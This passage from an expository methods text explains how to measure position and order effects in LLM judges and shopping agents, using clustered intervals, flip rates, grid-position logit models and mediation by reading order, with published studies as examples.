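effective number of trials = total trials / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If six product pairs have 24 trials each and ρ is 0.3, the 144 trials give only as much information as about 18 independent ones. For a choice share of 70%, the standard error is then 10.7 percentage points, rather than the 3.8 that 144 independent trials would give. More repeats on those six pairs could never raise the equivalent number of independent trials above 6/0.3 = 20, so learning much more requires adding products.

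Researchers therefore *cluster* by item, treating all trials on one item as a unit. The simplest method is to average the cue's effect over slots for each item, then compute a mean and interval from these item averages. Buecheler and colleagues instead used the *cluster bootstrap*. They drew six product pairs at random from their six, with replacement, recalculated the result, and repeated this 2,000 times. For the best-seller sentence, the middle 95% of the results ran from 10.9% to 17.1%. Six items can produce only 462 different samples, and the researchers warn that such intervals may be too narrow. They also report each pair separately and recalculate the scarcity result with each pair left out in turn; it stays between 1.5% and 1.7%.

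The right cluster depends on what the researcher wants to generalise about. Ebadian and colleagues clustered by source paper, because their 1,858 pairs came from only 981 papers. Żatuchin asked whether models in general favour their own writing. Clustering by item was not enough to answer this, because results varied between combinations of writing model and choosing model by more than chance in the individual trials could explain. A regression on individual choices, clustered by item, still gave an apparently decisive result, almost four standard errors from zero.

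He therefore treated each combination as the unit of analysis. He calculated how much more often models chose their own text than expected, then repeated the calculation for all 120 ways of reassigning which of the five choosing models counted as "self". The actual preference was 1.9 points, and 14% of the reassignments produced a preference at least as large. The data give little evidence of self-preference, despite nearly 22,000 valid choices.

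### What to report

A study with two orders can give readers most of what they need in four results. The values below are for the running example.

| Result | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Target's share in each slot, with and without the cue | First: 95% and 88%. Second: 27% and 12% | Shows where the cue works and lets readers apply other weights |
| Flip rate, with the disagreement between repeats in the same order | 71% and 24% | Separates the effect of slot from chance |
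| Choices between two identical items | First item chosen 88% of the time | Reveals a slot preference or a default for ties |
| Pooled effect, its weights and an interval clustered by item | +11 points with equal weights, plus the interval | Answers the study's main question |

The flip rate should be reported with the direction of any lean, because it measures only how often choices change with the order. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Jev's choices flipped at almost the same rate in two studies, 8.8% and 8.5%, but Jev leaned towards the second item by 0.036 on the probability scale in the first study and had almost no overall lean in the other.

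A single flip rate is not enough if the model is allowed to answer "Equal". *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* divides pairs into four groups: the same winner in both orders, "Equal" in both, "Equal" in only one, and a full reversal. Counting only full reversals would overstate the consistency of a judge that switches between "Equal" and a winner when the order changes.

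Studies should also report how many replies contained no usable choice, because leaving them out can change the result. Żatuchin describes three runs in which GPT-3.5 chose between human film summaries and GPT-4's. Across these runs, the number of unusable replies rose from 22 to 94 to 142, and GPT-4's share of the remaining choices rose from 54% to 66% to 70%.

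## Order on web pages and in multi-step tasks

In most of the experiments so far, the model receives every item at once, in a single list. An agent that shops on the web gets its information in pieces. It reads a page of results, opens some listings, skips others, and may write to a seller and wait for an answer. Suppose an agent is shopping for a kettle, and the results page shows one particular kettle third. The agent opens that kettle's page first because the price looks good, reads two others, and then asks all three sellers about delivery. By the time it decides, "slot" could mean any of four things:

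| Order | Meaning | This kettle's place |
|---|---|---|
| Display order | Where the page shows the item | Third |
| Reading order | When the agent opens the item's own page | First |
| Order of arrival | When a seller's message or offer reaches the agent | Last, if its seller is slow to answer |
| Place in the context | Where the item's text stands in everything the model has received so far | Early for its page, late for its seller's message |

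The last of these can be hard to determine. An agent's software usually adds each new page to a record of the earlier steps, and the agent's own notes go into the same record. The kettle may therefore appear in the results, on its own page, in the notes and in a message. Shuffling the results page randomises only the display order.

### A shop page as a grid

Allouah and colleagues studied display order almost in isolation. Their mock shop, ACES, shows eight products in two rows of four, and the agent chooses from a screenshot of that one page. There are no product pages for the agent to open or skip.

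The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. On each page, they placed the products at random and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also tagged random products as "Sponsored", as "Overall Pick", or as having only a few left.

The researchers then fitted a *conditional logit* model, which works like the weights in the earlier ten-item example. Each product on a page gets a score,

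score = row + column + tags + price + rating + reviews + the product's own appeal,

and the agent chooses it with probability

e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all eight products).

A product's own appeal is the same in every cell of the grid, so the row and column terms come from comparing products with themselves in other cells. For eight products that differ only in position, the published coefficients imply these choice shares, where an even split would give each cell 12.5%:

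| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. Moving a product one step right from the top left corner would more than double its share with Claude Sonnet 4 and cut it by two thirds with GPT-4.1. A researcher who numbered the cells from 1 to 8 and looked for a steady decline would miss most of these effects.

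The same equation puts a price on a position, much as Buecheler and colleagues put a price on a cue. Because price enters as a logarithm, the premium that cancels a move from the bottom row to the top is

e^(row coefficient / size of price coefficient) − 1.

For Claude Sonnet 4 this is e^(1.224/1.623) − 1, or about 113%. It is 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The equivalent figures for the "Overall Pick" tag are 92%, 65% and 138%, so the top row had a larger effect than the shop's endorsement on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but a much smaller one on Gemini 2.5 Flash. ACES can separate the two effects because it assigns tags and positions independently, unlike a shop that lists its endorsed products first. However, the equation has no interaction term between tags and positions, so it can't show whether "Overall Pick" worked mainly in the top row.

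The preference for the top row is also less stable than the table suggests. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, and the official release reversed this. A later poster by Allouah and colleagues, covering Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, again reports that position effects differ between models.

Position also affects the models' choices when they read text instead of looking at a picture. When Allouah and colleagues supplied the products as a plain text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference with either pictures or text.

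Position could plausibly matter in a list of *tools* too. Tools are programs that an agent can call, such as a flight search, and outside companies often write their descriptions. In *Advertising to Agents*, marketing language in tool descriptions swayed models. If the model receives the whole list before it starts work, an experimenter can shuffle it like a list of products.

An agent may call tools many times in one session, and it may favour a tool that worked earlier regardless of its position in the list. It is therefore safer to shuffle the list for each session, and either analyse the first call separately or treat the session as the unit of analysis. Some systems also search a large catalogue and show the model only the best matches, so a seller's new wording can move a tool up the list, as it can with a web page in a search engine.

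### Two pages in two tabs

Cherep and colleagues had agents read one page after another. Their framework, ABxLab, opens two product pages in separate browser tabs and gives the agent ten actions to put one product in the cart. According to the project's website, the software intercepts each page and alters it before the agent receives it, so it can add a sentence or equalise two prices in an existing shop. The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models.

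The order effect below is the rate at which a model chose a product it viewed first, minus the rate for a product it viewed second. The cue effect is the average gain from ten added sentences, such as "This product is a best seller!" Both are in percentage points. "Matched" pairs had the same rating and price, while "unmatched" pairs could differ moderately in both.

| Model | Order, unmatched | Order, matched | Cue, unmatched | Cue, matched |
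|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −5.1 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −23.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | −39.5 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −47.4 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | −42.7 | 0.7 | −5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Order had a statistically significant effect on 13 of the 17 models when the pairs were matched, but on only four when they were unmatched. Among 30 people who chose between the unmatched pairs, order had an effect of 4 points, which could be due to chance, and cues had an effect of about 10 points.

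The unmatched and matched trials used different pairs of products, so the table does not isolate the effect of matching. Cherep and colleagues also ran the matched pairs with their original prices. Equalising those prices strengthened the order effect for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from −10.5 points to −47.4, as one would expect if order mainly decides near-ties. But it weakened the effect for Claude Sonnet 4, from −38.3 points to −23.5.

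GPT-4.1 Nano chose mostly by position in this task. Its position effect of 92.7 points means that it chose the first product about 96% of the time, and the cues had no measurable effect. It may have compared the two pages and preferred the first, or it may have bought the first product without opening the second tab. A log of the tabs it opened would distinguish these two explanations.

More surprisingly, 12 of the 13 affected models favoured the product they viewed *second* in matched pairs. GPT-4o picked the first-viewed product only about 30% of the time, yet it nearly always took the first of two identical products when Buecheler and colleagues put both in one prompt. The position a model favours in a list is evidently a poor guide to the position it favours across pages. Perhaps the later page has an advantage because it is closer to the end of the context when the agent decides.

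Another possible reason is that the agents judged the products along the way, since ABxLab prompts them to write out their reasoning and a short memory before each action. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* examines whether asking for a judgement while evidence is still coming in, rather than only at the end, changes the result. Many models differed from people in how timing affected them, and newer models had stronger position biases than their predecessors. On factual questions, by contrast, newer models mostly have flatter curves.

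Some of the agreement between models in ABxLab could also be luck. The basic design combined ten sentences, 50 product pairs and three conditions (no cue, cue on the first product, cue on the second). This balances the cue between the two positions, but the order of the products was random within each pair, and the pairs were not also run in reverse. If each pair kept the order it drew, the better product may have come second in most of the 50 pairs, which would make every model seem to favour the later page. For a model that always chose the better product, the apparent order effect would have a standard deviation of about 14 points. Chance could therefore explain GPT-4.1's −13.6 points, but it is very unlikely to explain the effects of 40 or 50 points. Running each pair in both orders would have ruled out this explanation.

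### Opening a listing and choosing it

When an agent can skip listings, a product has to pass two stages. The agent must open it and then prefer it:

chance of purchase = chance of opening × chance of choosing it once opened.

Suppose an agent opens the top listing in 90% of sessions and a middle one in 60%, and buys each product it opens 20% of the time. The top product then sells in 18% of sessions and the middle one in 12%. The six-point gap is a real position effect, but the agent has no preference for the top product once it has read both pages. To narrow the gap, the middle seller would need a cue that gets the agent to open the listing, since better text on the product page would do little.

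Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, separated these stages in 7,000 sessions with five models at different levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts. The agents searched more widely than human shoppers in field data. Both were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, but rank affected the agents less.

The agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the list, a pattern that people in the field data did not show. Wadi and Ma liken it to the lost-in-the-middle effect, but the resemblance may be superficial. In the original experiments on that effect, the model had received the middle passage and made poor use of it, while here the agent never opens the page.

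At the choice stage, position effects appeared mainly at lower reasoning effort, and higher effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one. Wadi and Ma suggest that displayed attributes may matter more than placement when people delegate their shopping, and that how someone configures an agent affects its exposure to position bias. ABxLab only partly supports this. Two reasoning models, GPT-5 and o3, had order effects of 5 points or less in matched pairs, but GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reason, had effects above 40 points. However, varying the effort within one model is a better test than comparing different models, as ABxLab does here.

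The probability that an agent chooses a product after opening it should also be interpreted carefully, because agents do not open listings at random. An agent that scrolls past most of the middle of a page presumably stops for the products that look best. The middle listings it opens would then be stronger than the average top listing it opens, and it could choose them just as often even if their position puts them at a disadvantage in the final choice. Shuffling the products does not prevent this, because the agent decides which listings to open after the shuffle.

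### The first offer to arrive

In some markets the agent has to wait for sellers to respond. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built, in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. A buying agent searches, receives a list of names and descriptions, and writes to the businesses it chooses. They reply with offers, and the agent pays for one.

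The researchers first tested display order with three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the business listed third in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches.

The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. In some settings GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Shuffling only the search results would have revealed almost no position effects in these frontier models.

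These percentages may come from only 15 purchases, since nine of 15 is 60% and two of 15 is 13.3%. If so, a business that won a third of them could have a true share anywhere from about 12% to 62%, so "about equally often" would be weak evidence. If the first offer wins every time, that result is convincing even in a sample this small.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents take the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers. If so, this effect differs from position effects in a list, because an agent that pays at once never receives the later offers and so cannot have judged them worse. An experimenter could check by holding back the offers until all are ready, then delivering them together in random order. If the agent still favours the first offer listed, it has a preference for that slot. If the preference disappears, the agent was stopping early.

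How to interpret the result also depends on what determined the order of arrival. If the software assigned the order at random, the first offer's advantage was caused by arriving first. If offers came in as sellers answered, the first reply would usually have come from the business the agent contacted first, and the agent may have chosen that business because it already preferred it.

Taking the first offer can leave the customer worse off when a later one is better. The researchers measured customers' total benefit as the value of orders that met their needs minus what they paid. When they raised the number of search results from three to 100, total benefit fell by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 4% for GPT-4o. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led some agents to contact poorly matched businesses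 and then accept their early offers, but they did not test this explanation separately.

### When the cue changes the reading order

An experimenter sets the display order, but the agent chooses what to open, and a cue visible on the results page can change that choice. A likely example comes from the manipulation tests in *Magentic Marketplace*, where businesses put invented awards and customer counts in their descriptions, which the buying agent sees when it searches. Such text could lead the agent to message a business earlier, and so receive its offer earlier, as well as making the offer itself more attractive.

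It may seem natural to correct for this by comparing only trials with the same reading order. Suppose a results page shows two equally good products in random order, and in half of the trials one of them, the target, has a best-seller badge. The agent opens both pages and then chooses:

| | Opens target first | Chooses target if opened first | Chooses target if opened second | Chooses target overall |
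|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the badge | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| With the badge | 80% | 70% | 50% | 66% |

The last figure in the bottom row is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%, so the badge raises the target's share by 16 points. Within each reading order, however, it raises the share by only 10. The other 6 points come from the badge making the agent open the target first 30 percentage points more often, when being first is worth 20 points:

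0.30 × 20 = 6.

Statisticians call reading order a *mediator* here, because the badge affects the choice partly through it. Adjusting for a mediator removes that part of the effect. The slot was a nuisance in the earlier examples of confounding because something other than the cue had set it. Here the cue itself changes the order, and a seller who adds the badge gains the full 16 points. The 10 points measure only how much the badge would sway the agent if it could not affect what the agent reads first.

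Even that narrower answer can be wrong if something else influences both whether the agent opens the target first and whether it chooses it. Suppose neither the badge nor the reading order affects the final choice. Half the targets are strong products, which the agent chooses 80% of the time, and half are weak, which it chooses 20% of the time. Without the badge, it opens 80% of the strong targets and 20% of the weak ones first. With the badge, it opens all the strong targets and half the weak ones first.

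| | Target's share if opened first | Target's share if opened second | Target's share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the badge | 68% | 32% | 50% |
| With the badge | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Apparent effect | −8 points | −12 points | 0 points |

The badge has no effect on the agent's choices, and the overall comparison correctly shows this. Comparing trials with the same reading order makes the badge look harmful whether the agent opens the target first or second. This happens because the badge moves more weak targets into the group the agent opens first and leaves only weak ones in the group it opens second.

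In this example, comparing each product with itself would solve the problem, because strong and weak products have the same share with and without the badge. With real agents, however, one run may begin with a note that the customer probably wants something durable, and that note could affect both what the agent opens and what it buys. A researcher can't adjust for every such influence, whether by comparing each product with itself or by adding a term for reading order to a regression.

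### Which orders an experimenter can set

| Order | Can the experimenter randomise it? |
|---|---|
| Display order | Yes, by shuffling the page before the agent receives it |
| Order of arrival | Yes in a simulation, by holding offers and releasing them in a random order. In a live market it can usually only be recorded |
| Reading order | Only by taking the decision away from the agent and showing it the pages in a random order |
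| Place in the context | Partly, by rebuilding the record of a session with the pages swapped |

An agent that browses freely chooses the order in which it reads pages, so the experimenter can only record that order. The experimenter can randomise the order by choosing the sequence in which the agent sees the pages, but the experiment then no longer measures how the cue attracts the agent to a page.

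Experimenters can use the two kinds of trial together. In the badge example, free browsing gives the full effect of 16 points. If the experimenter instead assigned the reading order, with the target first in half the trials, the badge would raise the target's share from 50% to 60%, an effect of 10 points. The 6-point difference estimates how much of the full effect comes from the badge changing the reading order. This estimate is only approximate, since an agent may treat a page differently when it did not choose to open it.

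Rebuilding a session isolates the effect of a page's position in the context. The experimenter stops an agent just before it decides, swaps the text of two product pages in the record, and has the model make the final choice again. The agent's own notes complicate this method, because a note such as "cheaper than the last one" no longer fits after the swap, and removing the notes changes the information available to the model.

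The position of the cue also matters. A badge on the results page can influence both which pages the agent opens and which product it chooses. ABxLab puts its sentences below the title on the product page, so the agent can read them only after opening that page. They can't influence whether it opens the page, but they might still persuade it to buy without opening the other product's page.

Where the cue appears also determines which sessions a researcher may leave out. Suppose the cue is only on the target's own page, the agent opens that page in 40% of sessions, and the cue raises the target's share by 25 points in those sessions. Over all sessions, the gain is 10 points. Both comparisons are fair, because the agent decided to open the page before it could see the cue. If the cue were on the results page, it could affect whether the agent opened the target, so the sessions in which the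 agent did so would not be comparable with and without the cue. Leaving out the other sessions would then bias the comparison in the same way as adjusting for reading order, so the researcher should count every session.
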